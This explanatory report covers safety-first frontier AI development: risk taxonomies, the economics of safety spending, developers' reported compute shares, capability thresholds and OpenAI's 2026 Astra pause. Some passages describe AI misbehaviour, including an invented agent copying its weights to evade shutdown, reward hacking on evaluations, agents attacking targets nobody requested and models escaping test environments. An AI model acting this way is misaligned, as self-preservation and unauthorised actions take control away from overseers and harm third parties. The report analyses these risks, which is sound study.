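# Safety-first AI development: managing accidents, misuse and loss of control under commercial competition

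## The three risks and what "safety-first" means

Safety-first AI development is an approach to building advanced AI in which evidence of danger can change what a company releases and when. It mainly concerns frontier developers, companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. These companies have to prevent three kinds of serious harm: accidents, which are unintended; misuse, in which someone deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm; and loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the will of the people responsible for it and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. The companies also compete for customers, investors and staff, and a rival may pull ahead while they run safety tests.

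### How a frontier model is made and used

An AI model of this kind consists mostly of numbers called weights. The model is a network of simple processing units, and each weight sets how strongly one unit acts on another. During training, software adjusts the weights slightly each time the model's output misses its target, over an enormous number of rounds. Because nobody writes the weights by hand, developers cannot look up what the model will do in a new situation, as they might with an ordinary program, and have to infer it from tests. The weights are stored in a file, so anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model.

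The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, describes AI development as a series of stages that overlap in practice. Developers first collect and clean vast amounts of text, images and other data. In pretraining, the model works through billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting model has broad knowledge but is not yet very useful as an assistant. Post-training shapes its behaviour, largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For mathematics and code, a program can check the answer automatically. Whether a person or a program assigns it, the score only approximates what the developer wants, and a model can learn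 to score highly without doing what the developer intended.

Developers alternate this training with tests until they are satisfied with the results. They then combine the model with other software, such as a filter for harmful requests or a connection to the web. With enough of these additions the product becomes an agent, which the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines as a system that can plan and carry out multi-step tasks, use tools and interact with its surroundings, with relatively little human intervention. An agent's bad decision can take effect before anyone has read it, whereas a chatbot's bad answer goes to a person who chooses whether to act on it.

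Developers often use a model inside the company, for instance to write code or run experiments, before releasing it to the public or without ever releasing it. This is called internal deployment, and outsiders see little of it. If a company does release the model, it can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, which lets it watch what customers do and withdraw the model if necessary. Or it can publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight". The company cannot recall an open-weight model, and users can remove its safeguards more easily.

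### Three kinds of harm

Two questions sort most cases. Did any person intend the harm? And can the people responsible for the system still stop it?

An accident is harm that no person intended, caused by a fault in a model, its setting or the organisation running it. Suppose a hospital pharmacy uses an agent to remove duplicate entries from its records, and the agent merges two patients who share a name and a birthday. A pharmacist notices the next morning, switches the agent off and restores the backup. This is an accident rather than misuse or loss of control, because nobody intended the error and the pharmacist could stop the agent.

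Misuse is the deliberate use of a model to cause harm. Suppose a fraudster has a model write invoices in the style of real suppliers and sends them to four thousand small firms. The model has done what its user asked without malfunctioning, and a more capable model would have written more convincing invoices.

As an example of loss of control, suppose a developer's agent runs long experiments internally, and training has rewarded it for finishing them. Before a scheduled shutdown, it copies its own weights and instructions to rented servers. Staff turn off the original, but the copies keep running, and nobody knows where they all are.

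Because the two questions are independent, one event can fall under two headings. Suppose a criminal downloads an open-weight model and sets it up as an agent to steal one firm's payroll data. The agent gets in, spreads to the networks of the firm's suppliers, and keeps going after the criminal tries to stop it. The event began as misuse and turned into loss of control. A developer that classified it only as misuse would focus on refusing criminals and might never investigate why no one, including the agent's own user, could stop it.

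Work on one risk can also make another worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques, the methods developers use to try to make a model pursue what people want, plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. A model that follows instructions more faithfully may also do so for people who intend harm. The two authors think this conflict is avoidable in principle. To reduce it, they look to sturdier safeguards, methods for controlling a model whatever it pursues and, above all, good governance.

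### Other ways of dividing the risks

By 2019, analysts routinely divided AI risk into accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that this division directs attention to the last link in a chain of causes, either the person who misused the system or the system that failed. One of their examples is the self-driving Uber car that killed a person in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

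The crash was an accident because nobody intended a death, but calling it an accident doesn't excuse anyone. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also ask why the engineers made that choice, and whether other engineers under the same pressure would have chosen differently. They call this a structural perspective. It covers both how AI can change the incentives people face and how incentives change the way people build AI. Commercial competition is a structural cause in this sense, because it makes all three harms more likely without being a fourth kind of harm. Their scheme has no separate category for loss of control, which would presumably count as an accident because the system behaves in a way nobody intended.

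*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) sorts risks by who, if anyone, has bad intent, because that determines which safeguards help. The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that matches the top one per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It identifies four areas of risk. In misuse, the user is the adversary. In misalignment, the AI system "knowingly" causes harm that its developer did not intend. Mistakes are harms the system causes without knowing it, and structural risks arise among many people, organisations or systems with no single one at fault.

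"Knowingly" is meant broadly here and covers any harm whose cause lies in the system or its training. If raters rewarded a model for agreeing with them, its later flattery counts as misalignment. If a model jokes about death to a user who hasn't mentioned being at a funeral, that is a mistake. Shah and colleagues also warn that the areas overlap, giving the example of a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help smuggle its weights out of the company. They advise applying the safeguards for both misuse and misalignment in such cases.

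They then set mistakes and structural risks aside. They reason that structural risks often need new norms and institutions, which a single developer can hardly supply. For mistakes, they argue that ordinary safety engineering has already made severe harm from human error extremely unlikely and should work about as well for AI. The second argument is weaker, because two of the remedies they list, keeping AI out of settings with extreme stakes and releasing it in stages, are business decisions of the kind that went wrong at Uber. Their definition of misuse also requires that the harm go against the developer's intent, so a developer that intends harm fits none of their categories.

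The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It classes loss of control as a malfunction, alongside unreliability, and counts only cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A runaway agent that engineers recapture without great difficulty does not count, although its developer would badly want to know about it. The discussion concentrates on "active" loss of control, where systems undermine oversight, rather than the "passive" kind, where people rely on AI so heavily that they stop deciding things for themselves. The systemic group includes harm from products that work as intended, such as lost jobs and weakened critical thinking, which the other schemes mostly leave out. The report discusses competition in its chapter on managing risk, as a pressure on developers rather than a separate risk.

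The three schemes would sort the invented cases like this:

| Event | Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Shah and colleagues | *International AI Safety Report 2026* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident: merged patient records | Accident | Mistake, or misalignment if the cause lay in training | Malfunction (reliability) |
| Misuse: forged invoices | Misuse | Misuse | Malicious use |
| Loss of control: copied agent | Accident | Misalignment | Malfunction (loss of control, if nobody can recover the copies at bearable cost) |

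A newer classification, from the World Internet Conference, has five areas: misuse and crime, the integrity of information, critical systems, social and structural effects, and catastrophic risks. It groups risks mainly by where the harm occurs, which helps a government decide which ministry should act. Classifying them by cause is more useful to a developer, because finding faults, keeping out adversaries and preserving the power to stop a system are jobs for different staff. However, this narrower scheme leaves out unemployment and over-reliance, which laboratory testing would not prevent.

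### The technical agenda and the problem of externalities

Much of the technical work on these risks goes back to a paper from 2016. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wanted to move discussion away from superintelligent machines and towards faults that engineers could study in the systems of the day. They described an accident as a case where a designer had a task in mind and the system built for it produced harmful and unexpected results, and they set out five research problems with the help of an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

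- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route.
- Reward hacking: paid for seeing no mess, it switches off its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: it should throw away sweet wrappers but keep a stray phone, and people cannot check every item.
- Safe exploration: it may try out mopping techniques, but not on an electrical socket.
- Distributional shift: habits it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

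The first two problems arise when the designer has specified the wrong goal. The third arises when the right goal takes too many resources to check often, and the last two come from the learning process itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes reward hacking in real tests rather than an imaginary office, with models finding loopholes in the evaluations meant to measure them. The agenda has also grown since 2016, when none of the five problems was assessing the risk of loss of control or building secure facilities in which to run evaluations. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has separate headings for both.

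In discussing the vase, Amodei and colleagues remark that avoiding side effects is a proxy for avoiding negative externalities. A negative externality is a cost of someone's action that falls on others, which leaves the person acting with too little reason to avoid it. Just as the robot's reward leaves out the vase, a company's accounts may leave out most of the damage its product could do.

Suppose releasing a model a month early would earn a developer $40 million but add a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster costing $100 billion. The expected damage is $100 million, so the early release is a net loss for society as a whole. But if the developer would bear only $5 billion of the damage, through lawsuits and lost customers, its own expected cost is $5 million, and the early release looks profitable even if nobody at the company is malicious or careless.

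### A meaning that can be tested

Any company can say it puts safety first, so the phrase needs a meaning that somebody could check. A workable definition is that safety findings can delay, restrict or cancel a product, and that the people responsible for those findings have the staff and computing power to produce them in time.

A developer can fail either part separately. A safety team with a formal veto but only four members and hardly any chips will approve models it has had no time to examine. A large, well-equipped team may write an alarming report and still see the model launch on the advertised date. Safety was overruled in this way, on a small scale, when Uber's engineers turned off a working safety system in their car for the sake of appearances.

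To judge whether a developer puts safety first, an outsider needs to see particular decisions, such as a delayed launch or a withheld feature, together with the finding that caused each one. The decisions alone can mislead, because a developer that has never delayed a launch may have had no problems to find, and one whose product is simply late may call itself cautious.

A safety-first developer still tries to deliver the benefits of AI. Shah and colleagues point out that never building AGI would avoid all its harms but also forgo its benefits. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the size of the risk depends on developers' choices, including whether they are willing, or required, to hold a model back when something looks wrong. Amodei, first author of the 2016 paper, now runs Anthropic, and he writes that the company has at many points given up revenue or part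 of its lead for such reasons. His account of his own company needs the same evidence as anyone else's would.

### Why the question became pressing in 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which used evidence published before December 2025, judged that AI systems still lacked the capabilities for loss of control in the strict sense. Agents lost track of long tasks and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles, although the length of task they could handle alone had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By September 2026, Amodei (2026) was reporting in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that progress had become drastically faster since roughly the summer. He attributed this mainly to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, known as recursive self-improvement. He also cited the incident named after the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents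 attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He argues that a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant cyberattacks. He now fears that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. This is one executive's forecast about a technology he sells, and its timing may well be wrong, but the attack that prompted it did happen. In November 2026, the World Internet Conference still found the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe poorly understood, but counted misuse and crime among the risks already doing real damage.

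## How much a developer should spend on safety

Every chip that a safety team uses could instead be serving customers or training the next model, so a developer has to decide how many the team gets. Economic theory gives a fairly clear reason to expect developers to choose too few, but it is much less help in finding the right number.

### Why the company's own answer is too low

The main reason is that most of the damage from a disaster would fall on others (the externality described earlier). A company also cannot lose more than it is worth. If a disaster bankrupts the company, its owners lose the same amount whether the damage is $2 trillion or $20 trillion, so they have no financial reason to spend more to prevent the larger disaster.

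If a developer finds a better way to detect deception in a model and publishes it, rivals can use the method for free, so the developer has paid for research that mostly benefits others. Competition adds to the cost of safety work, because the developer also loses revenue when customers leave for a faster rival.

Some commercial pressures favor spending on safety. Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that rival companies became much more interested in the practice after losing a few candidates over it. Customers may also pay more for a reliable product. For these reasons, even a purely selfish developer will usually spend something on safety.

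### A worked example

Suppose a developer has $100 billion to spend and puts a share *s* of it into safety, so that *s* = 0.1 means $10 billion. The chance that it causes a disaster is

p(s) = 0.20 × e^(−10s)

where e is about 2.718. With no safety spending the chance is 20%, and each further $6.9 billion halves it. All of these numbers are invented.

The developer wants to minimise the sum of its safety spending and its expected loss. If a disaster would cost it $100 billion, that sum, in billions of dollars, is

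C(s) = 100s + 100 × 0.20 × e^(−10s) = 100s + 20e^(−10s)

Spending more makes sense as long as another dollar of safety cuts the expected loss by more than a dollar. The first dollar cuts it by $2. Later dollars achieve less, and the developer should stop when the saving has fallen to exactly $1, which is where the derivative of C(s) equals zero:

100 − 200e^(−10s) = 0

e^(−10s) = 0.5

s = ln 2 ÷ 10 ≈ 0.07

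The developer spends about $7 billion and accepts a 10% chance of disaster.

If we count everyone's loss, which is $1,000 billion, the first dollar spent on safety saves $20 instead of $2, and the condition becomes 100 − 2,000e^(−10s) = 0. That gives e^(−10s) = 0.05 and s = ln 20 ÷ 10 ≈ 0.30. The best share to spend on safety is about 30%, which leaves a 1% chance of disaster.

If the developer's own loss is again $100 billion, but each dollar it spends on safety also costs it another dollar in sales to a competitor, the spending term doubles to 200s. The condition becomes 200 − 200e^(−10s) = 0, which holds only at s = 0. The first safety dollar still saves $2, but it now also costs $2, and every later one costs more than it saves. The developer therefore spends nothing on safety, and the chance of disaster stays at 20%.

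The table adds safety spending to expected loss at each of the three shares, leaving out the lost sales.

| Share spent on safety | Chance of disaster | Cost to the developer | Cost to everyone, developer included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | $20bn | $200bn |
| 7% | 10% | $17bn | $107bn |
| 30% | 1% | $31bn | $40bn |

Raising safety spending from 7% to 30% would cost the developer $14 billion and leave society as a whole $67 billion better off. Competition doesn't change the best share for society much, if at all, because a competitor gains most of the sales that a company loses.

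### Which assumptions carry the result

The gap between the developer's choice and society's comes from a single assumption, that the developer bears a tenth of the damage. The percentages are sensitive to the assumptions behind them.

These results depend heavily on the 10 in the exponent, which sets how well safety spending works. If it were 5, the first dollar the developer spent on safety would save it only $1, so it would spend nothing, while the share that is best for everyone would rise to 46%. If it were 20, the developer would still spend about 7%, but the share that is best for everyone would fall to 18%. So learning that safety research works better than expected can be a reason to spend less on it.

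The amount a developer should spend also depends on how much competition adds to the real cost of safety. If each dollar spent on safety really costs the developer $1.50 rather than $2, the developer spends 3% instead of nothing. If safety attracts enough staff and customers to bring the real cost down to 50 cents, the developer spends 14%.

The smooth curve implies that the first dollar spent on safety is the most useful, but a half-built secure data centre may be worth nothing, so a developer that can't afford all of it might reasonably build none. The example also assumes that only this developer can cause the disaster. Finally, $1,000 billion is a low estimate of the damage from a loss of control that nobody could reverse. If the damage were ten times as large, the best share to spend on safety would be 53%.

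Neither the 20% nor the 10 comes from data. A developer can estimate how a particular safeguard affects a particular attack, but there have been too few AI disasters to measure how much spending reduces their frequency. The formula is mainly useful for working out what someone must believe to defend a given budget.

### What developers report spending

The best-known figure is OpenAI's promise in July 2023 to give its new "Superalignment" team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team was to find ways of controlling AI systems smarter than all humans combined. Less than a year later, both of its leaders had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded it. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team, who said that it never received anything close to that amount and that executives repeatedly refused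 its requests for chips.

According to one of these people, OpenAI never told the team whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% at first and most of it at the end. All of Kahn's sources were anonymous, OpenAI did not respond to his questions, and one source disagreed with the others about when the trouble began. But Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, also said publicly that it had struggled to get computing power.

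Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge, the promised share of its computing capacity would soon have shrunk, because the pledge covered a fixed stock of chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimates that OpenAI's data-centre capacity grew about threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. At that rate, a fifth of the 2023 stock would have been about 2% of the company's capacity two years later.

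Researchers inside OpenAI continued to compete for chips. The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) reports that they had to apply to top executives for computing "credits", and that those who did not work on language models often got too little or none. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, replied that long-term, foundational research still took up most of the company's computing power and investment. Both accounts may be right, since foundational research includes much work on making models more capable. Neither account gives the share that went to safety.

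A more concrete number came in August 2026, with OpenAI's own estimate that its new monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead (Constantin, 2026). If the overhead applied to a whole job, work that used to need 100 chips would now need 120, and monitoring would take up a sixth of the total. The percentage matches the old pledge, but the pledge was for research into controlling future systems, whereas this overhead comes from monitoring systems already in use. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also said that the company had shifted "a lot of compute" to both alignment research and monitoring, but the remark, reproduced in the newsletter thezvi, did not include a number. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, so each percentage point is worth about $500 million.

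In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate that safety had taken about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in one week of July. Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, reports that when work served safety and capability equally, the company counted it as capability work, which makes the estimate conservative. The total excludes computing used to serve customers, and one week may be unrepresentative. Press accounts disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. Soni gives it as the safety share of research done by AI, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) gives it as the share of research computing that went to AI-driven work of every kind.

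Anthropic produced these numbers itself. It says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to have independent evaluators inside the company monitor such figures. Until they do, readers have to trust how Anthropic separates safety work from capability work.

Anthropic has also transferred dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, according to the Japanese outlet Mynavi News, which cites an essay by Amodei. More than 100 further transfers were under way at the end of November 2026. The shift looks substantial, but the figures are the company's own, and nobody can calculate what share of the technical staff they represent without knowing its total size. A computing budget leaves out what a developer gives up when it transfers a good engineer or postpones a training run.

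Outsiders can count a developer's publications without its help. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* finds that safety research makes up a steadily falling share of what Anthropic publishes. It acknowledges that safety's share of the actual work may not have changed, because the product teams may just have begun to publish more.

None of these numbers can go straight into the worked example. Anthropic's 6% is close to the selfish developer's 7% only by coincidence, because the example uses invented numbers and the two percentages are shares of different totals.

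### Taking computing power from customers or from research

A developer that wants to give safety a larger share of its computing power has to take it from something else. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) compares taking it from serving customers with taking it from capability research, which makes models stronger.

The model follows one company through a "takeoff period". This begins when AI can automate coding and ends when it surpasses the top human experts. At full speed the period lasts 18 months, with 50% of computing power going to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. At every moment there is a hazard, the chance per month of a permanent loss of control over AI:

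hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

F is the level of capability, h(F) is the danger of having a model of that capability in use for a month, and k(F) is the danger of each step up in capability, however fast the company takes it. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding 0.69 to it halves every later hazard. H is the total hazard over the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). For instance, a hazard of 1% a month for a year gives an H of 0.12 and a probability of about 11%. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan's companion paper on competing companies, explains this conversion.

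If a developer takes computing power for safety from its customers, stronger models still arrive on schedule, but customers get less service in the meantime. Taking it from research slows progress, which gives safety knowledge longer to build up before each dangerous level but also keeps the developer at each level longer, exposed to the risk of having such a model in use. With Gan's numbers, the benefit of the extra preparation time outweighs the added exposure, so a percentage point taken from research removes 25% more hazard than one taken from customers. It also delays the end of the takeoff period by about three days.

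That delay also affects customers, who wait longer for better models and for the computing power that research no longer needs once the period is over. If customers could use all of that released power at once, taking computing power from them now would remove more hazard per unit of service lost than taking it from research (0.084 against 0.062), so customers should give it up. If they could use none of it, the figure for research would rise to 0.111, and research should give up computing power as well.

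Gan then lets customers lose up to 11.5% of the service they would have received during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth. If the company keeps its shares of computing power constant, this loss allows safety's share to rise from 5% to about 15%, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Putting more into safety early lowers it further. The best rule of this kind starts with more than a third of all computing power in safety and returns to 5% halfway up the capability scale. It lowers the probability to 51% without delaying capability research. If the full-speed probability is 25% instead of 75%, the probability falls to 14%.

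These percentages come from a model and are not forecasts. Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower that figure to 40%. The fall to 51% therefore depends heavily on the assumption that safety research works well. The model also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period. When Gan lets the danger continue, a constant-share rule with the same budget leaves the probability of catastrophe at 99%.

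The choice between taking computing power for safety from capability research and taking it from customers is easily reversed. If research uses more than 64% of a developer's computing power, diverting some to safety delays research so little that safety's share should come from there, however much customers could use. According to Anthropic's prospectus, at least 73% of its computing spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, which under Gan's rule favors taking it from research. However, that figure includes free users and internal use, so research's share could be below 64%. The rule also depends on how quickly extra computing loses its value to customers, which is a judgment rather than a measurement.

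The advice to spend early is easier to use, because knowledge gained now reduces every later danger. Waiting could still be better if stronger models made safety research much more productive, but in Gan's scenario that productivity would have to rise more than threefold over the takeoff period.

### Safety work that also improves the product

A coding agent that stops deleting files by mistake is both safer and easier to sell. Because such work helps sales, its net cost in the terms of the worked example is less than a dollar for each dollar spent, and the developer will do plenty of it without persuasion. That is good for safety, but it makes a reported budget hard to interpret, since a company could meet a 30% target by relabelling spending it had already planned.

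In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) scored many language models on general capability and checked how closely the models' results on safety benchmarks followed that score. On many benchmarks the two rose together, so a developer could report progress in "safety" just by training a larger model. Such a benchmark may still measure something worth having, such as fewer false statements, but a higher score is not evidence that the safety budget produced the improvement.

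The overlap between safety and capability research also matters for planning. Gan tested fixed spending rules under 13 different assumptions about how safety research works. Not knowing how productive the research was did little harm, but not knowing whether it also sped up capability did far more, because any speedup changes how much a rule delays research and how much service customers lose. An outside evaluator might therefore do more good by checking how a company labels its projects than by estimating how effective each one is.

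A developer might spend $2 billion on making an office assistant follow instructions more exactly, and $200 million on finding out whether a model behaves differently when it has no reason to think anyone is watching. Both projects could reduce risk, and the first could easily reduce it more. But customers will pay for the first, while the second may only give the company a reason to postpone a product. An outsider therefore learns more from the smaller project about what the company would give up for safety.

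Training a stronger model for defence is the hardest spending to classify. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is the need for systems that can protect against other AI, but he adds that this must not become an excuse for recklessness. The argument has some force, because defenders will probably need capable models to find weaknesses before attackers do. But a company could use it to count its entire training budget as safety spending, so a safety budget that includes such training should at least list it separately.

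### The case that the risks are overstated

This reasoning assumes that a disaster is likely enough to be worth paying to prevent. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the view of AI behind that assumption. They expect AI to change the world as electricity and the internet did, over decades and under human control. In their view, a clever model does serious damage only if it has power over something important, and organisations are slow to hand over such power where mistakes could do serious harm. Meanwhile, people can use familiar protections such as limited access, audits, monitoring and fail-safes. They would put much of the effort against misuse into defences outside the model, such as better filters for fraudulent email. They also warn that trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands would concentrate power and leave society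 more fragile.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, also thinks the danger of an unstoppable AI takeover is overblown. He told TVW, a public-affairs broadcaster, that the biggest danger was centralised control of AI, because people will get their information through AI. Other sceptics add that talk of doomsday distracts from harm that is already happening and leads to rules that favour the largest companies.

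A sceptic can accept that disaster is possible and still consistently want a small safety budget. In the worked example with everyone's loss counted, if the chance of disaster without safety spending is 2% rather than 20%, the best share to spend on safety falls from 30% to 7%. At 1% it is zero, because the first dollar spent on safety then saves only a dollar.

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superintelligent AI built with current methods would go catastrophically wrong, gave TVW a much higher figure. He said the median view among AI researchers in one survey was something like a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all" if its development continues. At 10%, the same formula gives a best share of 23%, even with a loss of $1,000 billion, which is far too low for the deaths of everyone. The survey records opinion, and the researchers have no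 more experience of such a disaster than LeCun has. But a larger loss makes the sceptics' position harder to defend. If the loss were $10,000 billion, the best budget would be zero only if the chance were below 0.1%, and it is hard to see what evidence could support such confidence about a technology that changes every few months.

The incidents of 2026 also weaken the argument from slow adoption, because customers' caution offers little protection when a model gets out of its developer's own laboratory. The Hugging Face incident happened without a hospital or bank putting OpenAI's agents in charge of anything. TVW likewise mentions reports of models escaping their test environments and breaking into real companies.

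Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that such incidents call for better security and closer monitoring, which are on their own list of protections. Spending on those makes sense whether one expects an AI takeover or only expensive security breaches. The dispute is over funding research on how to control systems much more capable than today's, which OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to do. Nobody can yet test whether that research works on the systems it is meant for, and it may be too late to start once those systems exist.

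## Measuring dangerous capabilities and setting limits in advance

How much protection a model needs depends on what it can do. For example, a model needs a filter for requests about making biological weapons only if it can help with them, and in that case it needs several safeguards before strangers get access to it. Many developers therefore publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out in advance which capabilities call for which safeguards. Twelve had done so when METR, a research group that tests what AI models can do, compared the policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. METR found that the policies set limits called capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk and need new safeguards.

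Competition is a good reason to set the limit early. A company that waits for test results before deciding what counts as dangerous makes that decision when its product is finished and a rival's launch is in the news.

### From a route to harm to an accepted risk

Measuring dangerous capabilities starts with a threat model, a description of how an AI model could help cause a particular disaster. In the biological threat model of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), people with only basic technical training use an AI model to make a known biological weapon. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it meets five conditions. There must be a plausible route to the harm and a way to measure the ability that the route depends on. The harm must be severe, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be out of reach for someone with only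 the tools of 2021, and it must either happen immediately or be impossible to repair.

Such conditions also determine what a company leaves out. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in 2025 because it did not meet them. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), however, includes a threshold for harmful manipulation, which the company calls exploratory.

Next, the developer sets a threshold for the route. In OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "High" level for biology when it gives a novice meaningful help towards making a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. No test measures that directly, so staff choose proxy tests and decide beforehand which score would suggest that the model has reached the threshold. Some of OpenAI's tests cover practical matters, such as how to fix a failed laboratory procedure. If the scores are inconclusive, the company can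 consult experts or commission a laboratory study.

Once a model crosses the threshold, the developer lists the ways the harm could happen, matches each with safeguards, and decides how to measure whether they work. For a model at the High level in biology, OpenAI requires security controls during development and safeguards against misuse before release.

The last step is to judge the residual risk, the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. Suppose 1,000 people a year try to get a model's help with a weapon. Refusals and filters stop 99% of them, leaving 10, and staff who look for suspicious accounts catch nine of those in time, so one person a year gets through. But if the trick that beats the filters also hides the account from staff, all 10 get through, so the developer has to test the safeguards together as well as one at a time.

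The developer then has to decide whether one person a year is too many. OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Google DeepMind requires the remaining risk to be "acceptable". Both companies also take competitors into account, since a release adds less risk if a rival has already released an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards. That reasoning is sound for one company, but if every company reasons this way, the least careful developer sets the standard. To limit this, OpenAI has committed to announcing when it relaxes its safeguards for this reason and to keeping them more protective than the rival's.

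### How three developers set limits and who declares them crossed

OpenAI defines two levels of dangerous capability in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. A model at the High level makes an existing danger significantly worse, and OpenAI must have safeguards ready before releasing it. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of danger. It needs safeguards even during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified them.

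Google DeepMind builds its framework around "Critical Capability Levels". It sets a lower "alert threshold" for each level to warn staff before a model reaches it. Version 3.1, from April 2026, added "Tracked Capability Levels" for harm that would be significant but not severe. Google DeepMind requires safeguards against misuse only before external release, not before internal use or further training, although it still wants the model's weights protected. For models that could speed up AI research or escape oversight, it also requires safeguards before high-risk internal use.

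An outsider could check OpenAI's cyber threshold more easily than Google DeepMind's. OpenAI names feats that a model either can or cannot perform. A model reaches Google DeepMind's threshold if it provides enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", and reasonable people with the same test results could disagree about whether it had done so.

Anthropic's policy has changed the most. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the first version matched capability levels with required safeguards called AI Safety Levels. Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put those safeguards in place in time, but has since loosened that promise. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies instead on a safety roadmap and Risk Reports, and gives its recommendations for the whole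 industry separately. The policy had reached version 3.3 by 26 May 2026. Risk Reports can cover dangers that nobody foresaw when the company set its capability levels, but they give outsiders fewer fixed standards for judging the company.

| Developer | Form of the limits | When safeguards must be ready | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High and Critical levels in three areas | Before release at High; during development at Critical | An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends, company leaders decide, a board committee oversees |
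| Google DeepMind | Critical and Tracked Capability Levels, with earlier alerts | Before release; for some dangers, before high-risk internal use | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" |
| Anthropic | Risk Reports and a safety roadmap, in place of the earlier fixed ladder | Depends on the assessment in the reports | Anthropic, with provision for external review |

In each case the company judges its own product. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter's review of the April update, welcomes the new lower levels but criticizes the thin governance section and the overreliance on internal judgment. OpenAI names the groups involved, which makes it easier to ask who approved what, but its Safety Advisory Group consists of company leaders, and other leaders can reject the group's advice.

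Setting limits in advance also depends on the staff who measure dangerous capabilities. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### The case of GPT-6 Astra

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had to apply its Critical level to a real model for the first time. A model reaches that level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

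On 6 August, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached this level. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the next day, OpenAI announced that it was pausing internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It had also begun to monitor every use of Astra as an agent, including in training.

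OpenAI did not stop all work on Astra. The framework requires a halt when a model has reached Critical, and the company had said only that Astra might have. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reports that some training and testing of Astra met the new requirements, while a significant number of other jobs remained paused.

OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It was still rewriting the document on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later it judged Astra against the 2025 definition. OpenAI had set the limit in advance, but it decided much of how to respond to a model reaching that limit only after the model had arrived.

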